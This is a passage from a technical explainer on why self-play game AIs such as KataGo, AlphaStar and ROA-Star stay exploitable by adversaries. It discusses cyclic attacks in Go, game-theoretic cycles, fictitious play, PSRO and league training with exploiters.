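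Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another program, MiniGo, on positions with cyclic groups, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo had. The adversary's low win rates against programs other than KataGo therefore don't show that those programs were much better at judging cyclic groups. The adversary had learned to lead KataGo into these positions and was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. Another program might avoid the trap by choosing different moves, even if it misjudges cyclic groups just as badly. A person can adjust the plan when this happens, which may be why Pelrine did so much better against Leela Zero. However, Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits against the adversary and had only 4,096 in his nine-game series.

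These programs were trained separately but in much the same way, which suggests that their shared weakness comes from something in the common approach rather than an error specific to KataGo. According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack also works on a later program with a different type of network, and new adversaries can still beat versions of KataGo trained to resist the original adversary.

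Because an attack on one program can work on others, keeping a program's network secret may not protect it. An attacker can train an adversary against a public program, study how it wins, and try the same method on a private one. Wang's team was still trying to get access to FineArt, a strong Chinese program, when the explainer appeared. People have since beaten FineArt with the cyclic attack.

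## Why does self-play leave these weaknesses?

Self-play teaches a program to beat copies of itself, and it can become very good at this while still losing to an opponent who plays differently. Successive versions may beat each other in a cycle without improving overall. A program may forget how to answer strategies that its current opponents no longer use. It may never meet a tactic because its copies don't try it, or because it takes a long series of exact moves. Both copies may also misjudge the same situation, so neither punishes the other's mistake. In the Dota 2 and Go cases, the evidence points mostly to unfamiliar tactics and shared mistakes.

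### Going round in circles

In the invented game with three builds, rush usually beats economy, defence usually beats rush, and economy usually beats defence. Suppose a bot starts with economy, and each new version learns the best response to the one before. The second version rushes, the third defends, and the fourth plays economy again, just like the first, even though each version usually beats the one before it.

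Ratings can hide this. In the Elo system, a player who wins a share *p* of games against an opponent should be ahead by

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

points. A developer who tests each version only against the previous one would record steady progress:

| New version | Previous version | Win rate | Points gained | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | Economy | 70% | 147 | 147 |
| Defence | Rush | 75% | 191 | 338 |
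| Economy | Defence | 65% | 108 | 446 |

According to these ratings, the fourth version should win about 93% of its games against the first. But it wins half of them, because the two versions play the same way.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo ratings can reproduce a set of results only if the rating gaps implied by those results add up to zero around every loop of players. Here they add up to 446, so no set of ratings fits all three results. If every build played every other, ratings based on the average results would put all three within about 42 points of each other, and most of the apparent progress would disappear.

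Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a *transitive* part and a *cyclic* part. If φ(*v*, *w*) measures how well agent *v* does against agent *w*, the transitive part has the form

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

where *f* gives each agent a single rating. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses average out to zero over all opponents.

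The three-build game splits neatly if φ is the win rate minus 50% and all builds count equally. In the transitive part, defence is 5 percentage points better than the other two builds, which are level. In the cyclic part, each build beats the next by 20 points:

- Rush against economy: 0 + 20 = 20 points above even
- Defence against rush: 5 + 20 = 25 points above even
- Economy against defence: −5 + 20 = 15 points above even

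In a purely transitive game, a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play makes real progress. When a game also has a cyclic part, a new version can beat its predecessor and still lose to an earlier one. Balduzzi and colleagues say that cycles often arise when players move at the same time or can't see everything, as in StarCraft. They also warn that a limited set of opponents can hide a cycle, just as someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better choice.

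### Do strong players have fewer cycles?

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are common among middling players and become rarer as players get stronger. It compares the strategies in a game to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level form such cycles. The top is wide in the middle and narrow at both ends.

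They prove that the middle can be extremely wide. In Go, each player could start by placing stones on their own half of the board in a pattern that encodes their identity. Either player could still win at that point, or lose by resigning, so they could look up in an agreed table which of them should lose. The table can contain any cycle, and half a board has room for a code of about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Sensible people wouldn't play this way, and the proof doesn't show how many cycles exist among strong players.

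For evidence about strong players, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled roughly 1,000 search programs per game, of varying strength and including some that tried to lose. The games that people play for fun had the expected shape, but the test used only a 3-by-3 board for Go. For StarCraft II, they used agents from AlphaStar's training. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) later found that the number of cycles was strongly correlated with strength among these agents, unlike among the players in games such as Hex. However, *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) suggests that many players in real games can still be ranked from weakest to strongest, even when Elo gives the wrong win probabilities.

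Wang and colleagues see their Go results as evidence against the idea that very strong programs mostly escape cycles. KataGo beats professionals, but it loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat. This doesn't disprove the spinning-top theory, which puts perfect play at the narrow tip, because KataGo may be much further from perfect play than its results against people suggested. Search programs on a tiny board were also unlikely to include anything like an adversary trained to beat one opponent. But the Go results show that a program can be far stronger than any person and still be part of a cycle.

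Czarnecki and colleagues had already warned that a training algorithm that looks for any strategy that beats certain opponents may find one that is weak and highly exploitable. They cite the tricks people used against OpenAI Five as an example, and argue that cycles may cause more trouble for training algorithms than for human players.

A cycle among players also doesn't prove that KataGo's *training* went in circles. The final cyclic adversary did well against a KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training. It would probably have failed against such an old network if KataGo's weaknesses had kept changing, so the same weakness seems to have lasted through most of the training.

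### What theory guarantees

Suppose self-play has settled on a policy that no reply can beat on average when the players swap sides between games. Perfect play would also only break even in such a game, so the policy's exploitability is zero. If a program trained by self-play is exploitable, either its training hasn't settled or the training has missed a winning reply.

The three-build bot never settles, even though each version is a perfect reply to the last. In theory, it can stop cycling if each version replies to the average of all earlier versions, a method called fictitious play. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which nobody can exploit.

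*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) explains why this often fails in practice. The guarantee requires training to find a best response at every step, but reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximate one. Training may stop at a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy would do better. The network may be unable to represent the best response. It may also adapt too closely to its most recent opponents and neglect earlier ones.

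The Go results show that KataGo's training didn't meet the best-response condition. A best response would beat KataGo at least as often as the cyclic adversary does. Training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics chip, but self-play didn't produce a reply that exposed this weakness and caused training to correct it.

### Forgetting old answers

A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in every situation, so changing them to play better against the current opponent can make it play worse against previous ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how agents in self-play may forget how to play well against earlier versions of themselves.

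The usual precaution is to keep some old versions as opponents, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five. This can preserve answers to strategies the old versions used, but it can't supply an answer to a strategy none of them tried.

Practising against old versions also takes time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compared two agents in a card game, one trained against its current self and the other against versions saved earlier in the same run. With PPO, a standard learning method also used for OpenAI Five, the first agent scored 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% in three tests, and the second scored 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. With a different learning method, the gap was about four to six percentage points, and the second agent also did worse than one trained against a single scripted player.

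The proposed explanation is that games against old versions teach the agent little because it has already learned to punish their mistakes. The experiment suggests that forgetting wasn't the main thing holding these agents back. But the percentages measure average success, so they would barely change if the agent had a weakness that only one unusual opponent could exploit.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained KataGo against one adversary after another for nine rounds, keeping games from all the earlier rounds in its training data. The final version could beat every earlier adversary but lost to a newly trained one, so forgetting old defenses does not explain the loss.

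There is also little sign that forgetting caused the original weakness. A very early KataGo network mostly resisted the final cyclic adversary, but an attack on that early network also did badly against later ones. The networks probably had different weaknesses, and the early one may have resisted the adversary because it chose different moves rather than because it had a defense that later networks lost.

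AlphaStar's losses to cannon rushes are a more plausible example of forgetting, since agents in DeepMind's first league used these attacks early in training and then abandoned them. But AlphaStar may never have learned to stop cannon rushes the way people play them.

### Situations that never come up

In self-play, a program learns from games between two copies of itself. If neither copy uses a tactic, the program gets no practice against it.

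OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 bot learned to counter its own baiting trick through further self-play, because both copies of the bot used the trick. It learned to deal with Pajkatt's early magic wand only after OpenAI added that item build to training. The same learning method worked in both cases once the bot's opponents used the tactic.

Self-play removes many weaknesses. Wang and colleagues expect it to find the easy exploits during training and teach the program to resist them. The remaining weaknesses therefore probably involve situations the program seldom reaches when it plays itself. An opponent can create these situations on purpose, for example by leading creeps away from the lane or raiding an undefended base.

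Developers add randomness to try to widen the range of situations that arise in self-play. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind Go program that learned only from self-play, used several forms of exploration to keep its training stable. Its search also helped by examining more varied positions. But this exploration still starts with moves that the network rates as plausible, so it may miss positions that arise only after moves rated as bad.

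The developers of KataGo have therefore started some self-play games from positions that the program wouldn't normally reach. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks that took 5% to 10% of their starting positions or suggested moves from human games and other outside sources. One aim was to improve how KataGo played the *flying dagger*, an extremely complicated opening sequence associated with the professional player Mi Yuting. KataGo still played both sides, but it now had to deal with shapes it would otherwise have avoided.

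According to the release notes, the new networks might be slightly weaker than the old ones in pure self-play, because part of their training went to shapes that rarely came up there. The hope was that they would do better against other opponents, but this still needed testing. A developer who compared the networks only by playing them against each other might have rejected the more versatile one.

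*Updates and a New Run*, a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, describes a similar problem with one famous Go puzzle. Strong programs had become very good at ordinary games through ordinary self-play, but they missed many of the puzzle's key moves because its shapes are so unusual and its fights so precise. The post proposed training a program through self-play on the puzzle itself.

KataGo's later training provides a more direct test. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. Over the following months, the original adversary almost stopped winning. Other parts of the program were still improving, but such a large effect on one attack suggests that lack of practice had been an important cause of the weakness.

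### Strategies that are hard to discover

A program may occasionally try the start of a good strategy and still never learn it, because the strategy only works when completed. Suppose a tactic requires ten particular actions in a row, and the program has a 20% chance of choosing each one. It will complete the tactic about once in ten million attempts. If the program loses games because of unfinished attempts, training will make those actions less likely. If each probability drops to 10%, the program will complete the tactic about once in ten billion attempts.

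This may explain why OpenAI Five never learned to pull neutral monsters into a lane. It learned to attack Roshan only after the developers made him easy to kill in some training games.

The cyclic attack in Go is also hard to discover, because a player gives up much of the board long before getting anything in return. Even an adversary trained only to beat KataGo had to start against an early, weak version of it.

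Some weaknesses are much harder to find than others. The passing trick against KataGo took far less computation to find than the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues also tried several simple hand-written attacks on the version with the passing rule, but none worked well, and beating that version took a fairly sophisticated plan.

KataGo's self-play was even less likely to find such a plan. An adversary keeps training against a frozen opponent, so it can gradually improve a strategy that works only against that opponent. In self-play, a strategy must work against the current policy, which keeps changing. The program also gains nothing from an otherwise losing strategy that relies on the opponent making a particular mistake later, unless a training game happens to reach the position where the opponent would make it.

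### Mistakes that both copies share

Self-play can also fail to correct a mistake even when the relevant situation arises. In KataGo's training, one part of the network learns from the results of self-play games to predict who will win. Another part learns to choose the same moves as the search, which relies on the network's predictions.

Suppose KataGo is playing itself, and one side has a large ring of stones that the other could capture. Both sides use the same network, which wrongly rates the ring as safe, so the opponent plays elsewhere instead of attacking and the ring survives. If the ring's owner goes on to win, the result seems to confirm that the ring was safe, and the next version of the network learns the same mistake.

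These weaknesses are harder to correct when the situations that expose them are rare. Suppose a vulnerable ring appears in one game in 1,000, and the opponent tries to capture it in only 1% of those games. The network would then train on a capture in one game in 100,000, while the ring would survive in 99 times as many games. A stronger search would help only if it looked far enough ahead to find the capture despite the network's errors.

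An opponent with different habits can break this pattern. The adversary had learned to play without imitating KataGo, so it didn't inherit the error in how KataGo rated the rings as safe. The same applies to a human player who attacks a group that the program rates as secure.

Wang and colleagues looked for the mistake inside KataGo's network, which processes a position in a series of layers. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The network's internal signals were much the same for both positions up to layer 25, but a few differed sharply at layer 26. Training on cyclic positions changed those same signals in a similar way, which suggests they are connected with the weakness. The comparison doesn't show exactly what calculation the network gets wrong.

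KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that the type of network might be part of the cause. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points in small steps. Such a network could learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that works for ordinary shapes but fails for large rings. Separately trained programs used the same type of network, which would explain why they made the same mistake.

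However, Tseng and colleagues also found the weakness in a program with a different type of network. They think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may explore less and be left with a flawed way of judging groups. But they trained this program by self-play too, so their experiment doesn't rule out a more general problem with how neural networks learn.

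Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation either. Even after KataGo had trained on many games with cyclic groups, new adversaries beat it by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences when they defend against the attack. KataGo had learned to handle the rings it trained on without learning a rule that covers all rings.

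## Does training against a population of opponents remove them?

Training against a population of opponents removes some of these weaknesses, but only the ones that a member of the population finds. If a program keeps playing its old versions, it is less likely to forget how to beat them. DeepMind also trained agents specifically to beat AlphaStar. Playing against them made AlphaStar stronger, but it still lost to cannon rushes after 44 days of this training. ROA-Star, a later StarCraft II program with better exploiters, won 35 of 65 games against four professionals. Three of them played it 20 times each, and its early lead shrank as they became familiar with how it played.

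### Keeping old versions as opponents

Berner and colleagues had OpenAI Five play one in five of its training games against an earlier version of itself, to keep it from forgetting how to beat older strategies.

They added a copy of the program to the pool after every ten rounds of training. Each old version *i* had a quality score *q<sub>i</sub>*, and the chance of choosing it as the next opponent was

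$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current program beat version *i*, that version's score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of versions in the pool, and *η* is a constant that OpenAI set to 0.01. If the old version won, its score stayed the same.

Dividing by *p<sub>i</sub>* corrects for how often each version plays. A version that plays twice as often loses half as many points per defeat, so each game against the pool lowers a version's score, on average, by *η*/*N* times the current program's win rate against it. Suppose the pool has 100 versions, and the program beats version A 90% of the time and version B 50% of the time. Over 10,000 games against the pool, A's score falls by about 0.9 and B's by about 0.5. If their scores started equal, B is now e<sup>0.4</sup>, or about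 1.5, times as likely as A to be the next opponent.

When OpenAI Five was improving quickly, it soon stopped playing its older versions. As progress slowed, it played many more of them, but they all came from the same training run and so shared many habits. If none of them split-pushed the way the best team in the Arena did, the scores couldn't help OpenAI Five prepare for that strategy.

### Fictitious play

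In fictitious play, which the mathematician George Brown published in 1951, each new version learns the best response to an even mixture of all earlier versions. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium.

In the invented game with three builds, rush beats economy 70% of the time, defence beats rush 75%, and economy beats defence 65%. The first version plays economy, so the second one rushes. The third version faces an even mix of economy and rush. Rushing wins 60% of games against this mix and defending wins 55%, so the third version rushes too. Rushes now make up two-thirds of the mix, so the fourth version defends.

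The table shows how the mix develops. If two replies are equally good, the bot picks the one it used less recently.

| Versions so far | Rush | Economy | Defence | Win rate of the best response to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 52.3% |
| 39 | 7 | 19 | 13 | 51.4% |
| 69 | 14 | 32 | 23 | 50.9% |

After 69 versions, the mix is 20% rush, 46% economy and 33% defence, which is getting close to the equilibrium of 25%, 41.7% and 33.3%.

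However, only the mix of saved versions becomes safe. The 69th version always plays economy and still loses 70% of its games against a rush. To get the guarantee, the developer has to pick a saved version at random before each game or train a single network to imitate the mix.

Fictitious play is also slow. In a game like StarCraft, each version takes a lot of training, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that an agent wastes many games on old opponents it already beats almost every time.

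### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced a more selective method in 2017, called *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO). An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a good reply to given opponents, which in practice usually means reinforcement learning. The method repeats four steps:

1. Play all the policies in the pool against one another and record the win rates.
2. Work out the Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a policy from the pool.
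3. Train a new policy to beat that equilibrium mix.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

In the three-build game, the pool starts with economy alone. Rush beats economy, so the first new policy is rush, and the equilibrium of the two-build pool is to rush every time. The next policy trains only against rush and learns to defend. Once all three builds are in the pool, its equilibrium is the same as the full game's, and the process stops because no build wins more than half its games against that equilibrium. PSRO needed three policies to reach the exact equilibrium, while fictitious play was close but not exact after 69.

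But this mix is an equilibrium only among the policies in the pool. The fourth build considered earlier, which breaks even with rush and beats the other two 60% of the time, would win 57.5% of its games against the three-build mix. If training finds this build, PSRO adds it to the pool, and the bot can safely play it every time, because none of the other three wins more than half its games against it. If training doesn't find it, the process stops with the three-build mix, and a player using the fourth build can exploit the bot.

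PSRO also takes a lot of compute. Every new policy needs its own training run, and the number of match-ups to measure grows roughly with the square of the pool's size. A pool of 900 policies has over 400,000 pairs.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a population of current and past agents that play against one another. Vinyals and colleagues describe the method as related to PSRO. They trained 12 agents at the same time and gave each type of agent its own rule for choosing opponents, instead of solving for an equilibrium before training each new agent. They regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league as new players.

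| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one for each race | 3, one for each race | 6, two for each race |
| Opponents | Current main agents and saved players | Main agents | All saved players |
| When they save a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
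| Restart after saving? | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

At AlphaStar's training speed, 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

For the main agents, which later played on the public ladder, 35% of training games were self-play and 50% were against saved players of all kinds. The other 15% were against saved main exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

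A main exploiter only had to beat the current main agents, so it could use a strategy that was weak against everyone else. If the main agents were too strong for it to learn from, it practised against their earlier versions. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Each time an exploiter restarted, it began from a network trained only to imitate human games, which encouraged it to look for a different weakness.

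#### Choosing hard opponents

AlphaStar's agents picked saved opponents by a method called *prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP). If agent *A* beats opponent *B* with probability *x<sub>B</sub>*, the chance of choosing *B* is

$$\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum covers all the candidates *C*. The usual weighting was *f*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>. A larger *p* concentrates the games more heavily on the hardest opponents, and an opponent that the agent always beats is never chosen.

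Suppose *p* is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the easiest opponent in about 1% of these games, the middle one in 28% and the hardest in 71%.

In a league of 900 players, if opponents are chosen evenly, one that uses a newly found exploit appears in only about 0.1% of the agent's games. The agent could lose all of them with almost no effect on its average result, so training would do little to fix the weakness. Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) keeps selecting an opponent that beats the agent until the agent learns to beat it.

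But if an opponent is far too strong, the agent loses every game and learns little. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore used *f*(*x*) = *x*(1 − *x*), which favours opponents of similar strength. In the same example, this function gives the three opponents 18%, 50% and 32% of the games.

#### Human build orders

Exploiters don't help if they can't discover good strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries air units, it plays worse at first, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed before the new units improved its results.

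They therefore started every agent from a network that had learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games. During later training, they penalised agents for moving too far from this network's choices.

The main agents also had human builds to follow. Each build listed the first 20 buildings and units from a human game and summarised what the player made later. In some games, the agent received extra reward for staying close to the list, measured by how many changes would turn its own build into the human one. The main agents therefore kept practising many different openings, even if one was winning most often. They also trained without a set build, which is how they played on the ladder.

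#### Scale

Each of the 12 agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, with 16,000 matches running at once. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

### How much did each part of the league help?

Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the system with some parts removed. These tests used one map, only Protoss, and about a twentieth as many training steps as the final agents. Unless the table lists a different setting, the agents used human data, had no exploiters in their league, and split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. The ratings use a scale on which a bot that does nothing scores 0.

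| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Trained without human data | 149 |
| Built-in bot, "Very Easy" | 418 |
| Built-in bot, "Elite" | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Fictitious self-play only | 1,143 |
| PFSP only | 1,273 |
| Self-play only | 1,519 |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
| The same, with main and league exploiters | 1,824 |

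Human data made by far the biggest difference. Without it, the agent was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" bot. The exploiters added 284 points, but they had also started from human games. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well a league would work in a game without records of human play.

Training against old opponents barely improved the agent's rating, since self-play alone scored almost as high as the mixture of self-play and PFSP. But it did reduce forgetting, which the ratings did not show. Vinyals and colleagues measured forgetting by finding the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging this over training. The average was 46% for self-play alone and about 70% for the other three methods.

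The ratings come from games against a fixed set of test agents, so they don't measure exploitability. The set contained 17 agents trained to follow particular human strategies and 40 early players from a full league. Half of those 40 players were league exploiters, so the test may also have favoured agents that had trained with exploiters.

Other evidence suggests that league training largely prevented cycles among the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues looked for cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time, and found about 3 million that included an exploiter but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, and the equilibrium mix of the whole league gave most of its weight to recent players. AlphaStar's losses on the ladder came from people who played differently from the agents in the league.

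### Newer tests outside video games

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, compared training against a league with training against one fixed adversary.

The game has six players and lasts 100 turns. On each turn, one unit of a resource is available, and each player either claims it or yields. A single claimer gets the whole unit. If several players claim, some of the unit is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least. Cooperative players can share fairly by yielding, but a selfish player can then claim every turn and take everything. The cooperative players have to notice this and claim often enough to make the selfish strategy unprofitable, without wasting too much of the resource.

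Savcı trained one group of cooperative policies against an opponent that always claimed, and another against a growing league. Each time a new selfish opponent learned to exploit the cooperative players, it joined the league, and those players trained against the whole league. Savcı then froze each policy and trained a new selfish player against it. A fair share of the resource would be about 17%.

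| Share wasted when several players claim | Selfish player's share after training against one fixed adversary | Selfish player's share after league training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 22% |
| 50% | 34% | 23% |
| 70% | 34% | 25% |
| 90% | 37% | 20% |

League training left much less to exploit at every level of waste. But the cooperative players did worse against a simple program that always claims, especially when claiming together wasted a lot. With high waste, this program took more than the trained selfish player had. The trained player rarely claimed until near the end of the game because the others punished it, while the simple program claimed regardless. So the training had missed a better attack that takes one line of code. Savcı therefore reports the worse of the two results for each policy, a sensible precaution in other games too.

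This is a small game in which most players want to cooperate, so the numbers don't apply to StarCraft. Savcı also found that agents using other learning methods didn't become robust when trained against a league in the same way. A league can supply harder opponents, but the agent still needs a reward that leads it to learn a good defence.

Researchers have also used PFSP outside video games. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained simulated drones to catch another drone with nets. Both sides played half their games against the latest opponent and half against older ones chosen by PFSP. Training took about five and a half hours on one graphics card. Gavin and Bronz report that PFSP produced policies that coped better with different opponents.

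Gavin and Bronz also had to change the rules to deal with one exploit. The fleeing drone learned to stay close to the walls, which the pursuers avoided so as not to leave the arena. The new rule penalised the fleeing drone for going near the walls, which kept it in the middle. That is reasonable in a simulation, but a real intruder wouldn't follow the rule.

### When the league keeps finding the same strategies

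A league of many agents may still contain only a few strategies. Researchers at Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's league with far less computing power (Han, Xiong and colleagues, *TStarBot-X*, 2020). Their league generated training games at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. It had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, all playing Zerg.

The main agent kept getting stronger, but in several attempts it settled within days on an early attack, either a Zergling rush or a slightly later attack with Roaches, a sturdier ground unit. The rest of the league also used only a small range of units. Han and colleagues think the agents hadn't explored enough.

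AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day, which gave them enough training to catch up with the main agents. Tencent's smaller system would have needed more than ten days to run the same number of steps. With less training, Tencent's exploiters could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and they fell further behind as it improved. Games between two Zerg players also offered fewer chances to discover new strategies than AlphaStar's mixture of races.

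Han and colleagues responded with new types of exploiter:

- *Specific exploiters* began from networks trained on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers. They had six such networks to choose from.
- *Evolutionary exploiters* continued from the previous exploiter that did best against the main agent, instead of starting again. They could become very strong but tended to repeat the same strategy.
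- *Adaptive evolutionary exploiters* continued from an earlier exploiter that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. This gave the main agent opponents of similar strength and kept more strategies alive.

The main experiment used all but the plain evolutionary exploiters, along with AlphaStar's original types. The main agent was also taught some basic rules of the game, such as which units counter which, so that it didn't have to discover them by trial and error. The resulting league used a much wider range of units and strategies.

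After 57 days of training, TStarBot-X beat two human players from the Master league 11–0 and 13–0, and two from Grandmaster, the league above, 7–0 and 4–1. It didn't have to move a camera, which may have helped. These results show that it was strong, but each player had only 5 to 13 games to find a weakness.

### When exploiters stop finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's main exploiters won less often against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but the exploiters may instead have become worse at finding the remaining weaknesses. The league's own results are consistent with both explanations.

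Huang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. They suggest that each exploiter had to search the whole range of strategies by itself, which became too difficult once the main agent was strong. The cannon rushes on the ladder support their view, because people could still exploit a weakness in AlphaStar with a well-known attack even though its exploiters had become less successful.

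#### Giving exploiters a goal

Huang and colleagues designed ROA-Star so that most of its exploiters had a particular build to follow. They collected 193 builds from human games and tracked how often the main agent won with each build and how far it strayed from that build.

*Exploitative exploiters* started as copies of the current main agent and trained with one of its most successful builds. They already played this build well, so their training could focus on controlling units better and looking for weaknesses in battle.

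*Explorative exploiters* were first trained to imitate human games, and then each practised a build that the main agent executed badly. The main agent was most likely to be unprepared for these builds because it had rarely faced them in its own games.

AlphaStar's reward for following a build didn't work well for unfamiliar strategies. An agent could earn much of it by making the common units in the build, even if it left out the one building that the strategy depended on. ROA-Star's explorative exploiters instead got a reward for each correct item until their first mistake, so training pushed them towards the item they had missed.

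Huang and colleagues tested this on six unusual builds. With AlphaStar's reward, the agent never completed any of them in the right order. With the new method, once the agent had made all the earlier items correctly, it made the last one correctly between 50% and 80% of the time.

When a ROA-Star exploiter restarted, it had a 50% chance of becoming an explorative exploiter, a 30% chance of becoming an exploitative one, and a 20% chance of having no set build, as in AlphaStar.

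#### Predicting the opponent's strategy

Huang and colleagues also thought that AlphaStar lost to cannon rushes because it scouted too little. They trained a second network on human games to predict what the opponent was hiding: how many of each unit and building the opponent had, what technology it was researching, and whether it was building outside its own base. ROA-Star received a summary of these predictions along with what it could see.

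They then rewarded it for scouting that improved the predictions. During training, the computer knows what the opponent is really doing, so it can measure the prediction error *H*. Every 30 seconds, the agent received

$$r = \max\left(H(t) - \min_{t < t' < t+30\text{s}} H(t'),\ 0\right)$$

The reward is therefore the largest fall in the error during those 30 seconds, or zero if the error didn't fall. Suppose the opponent has secretly built a Stargate, which makes flying units, and the network gives this a 20% chance. The error for this prediction is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If a scout sees signs of flying units and the network's estimate rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11, and the agent earns a reward of 1.5. The agent isn't penalized when the error rises, because an opponent's strategy gets harder to predict as the game goes on.

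The predictions and the scouting reward helped. Huang and colleagues trained two agents for five days, one with these additions and one without, and tested them against opponents that each followed a single strategy. Against an attack with Stalkers that can teleport short distances, the agent with the additions won 52% of its games and the other won 22%. Against three other strategies, the additions raised the win rate by 6 to 10 percentage points.

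#### ROA-Star against a copy of AlphaStar

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with the same computing power, then tested both main agents against all the players from both leagues.

| | AlphaStar copy | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar copy won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against at least one opponent. ROA-Star had no such weakness against these players. The comparison somewhat favours ROA-Star, because it had trained in the league with the more varied exploiters, while the AlphaStar copy hadn't seen some of their strategies before. But human players would also bring strategies that the league had never used. The copy had much less training than the original AlphaStar, so the 1% doesn't show how badly the original would have done.

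### Did professionals find ROA-Star's weaknesses?

Huang and colleagues trained ROA-Star for 50 days before testing it against people. Three professionals each played it 20 times, ten games at first and another ten a week later. They could study replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to try different methods. A fourth professional, herO, played two best-of-three matches. Everyone played Protoss, and the three 20-game series were all on one map.

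| Player | World ranking among Protoss players | ROA-Star's wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| herO | 2 | 3–2 |
| Jieshi | 19 | 10–10 |
| Cyan | 25 | 12–8 |
| MacSed | 39 | 10–10 |
| Total | | 35–30 |

These results don't support Huang and colleagues' description of ROA-Star as "superhuman". It won 54% of its 65 games, so its true win rate against these players could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 66%. It played only five games against a player ranked in the top ten, herO, winning their first match 2–0 and losing the second 2–1. ROA-Star could compete with leading professionals, but it didn't clearly outplay them, even on the one map and with the one race it had trained for.

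The professionals also improved with practice. ROA-Star won at least three of its first five games against each of the three professionals who played it 20 times, since it would have won a best-of-five match against each. That is at least 9 wins in 15 games, or 60%. It won 32 of all 60 games, so it won at most 23 of the other 45, or 51%. Jieshi and MacSed each won at least 8 of their last 15 games.

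Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals didn't find a strategy that could beat ROA-Star repeatedly. The results support this. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo once he knew the cyclic attack, while none of the professionals won more than half of their 20 games against ROA-Star. Huang and colleagues also released a video in which ROA-Star scouts a professional's cannon rush in time to stop it, although one selected game doesn't show how often it could do so.

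ROA-Star was probably harder to exploit than AlphaStar. But the professionals had to find its weaknesses themselves, in 20 games each. KataGo beat human players for years before an adversary, trained on millions of games against it, found the cyclic attack. Huang and colleagues didn't freeze the final ROA-Star and train a new adversary against it, so its games against professionals can't rule out a similar weakness.

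## Do repairs hold when the attacker adapts?

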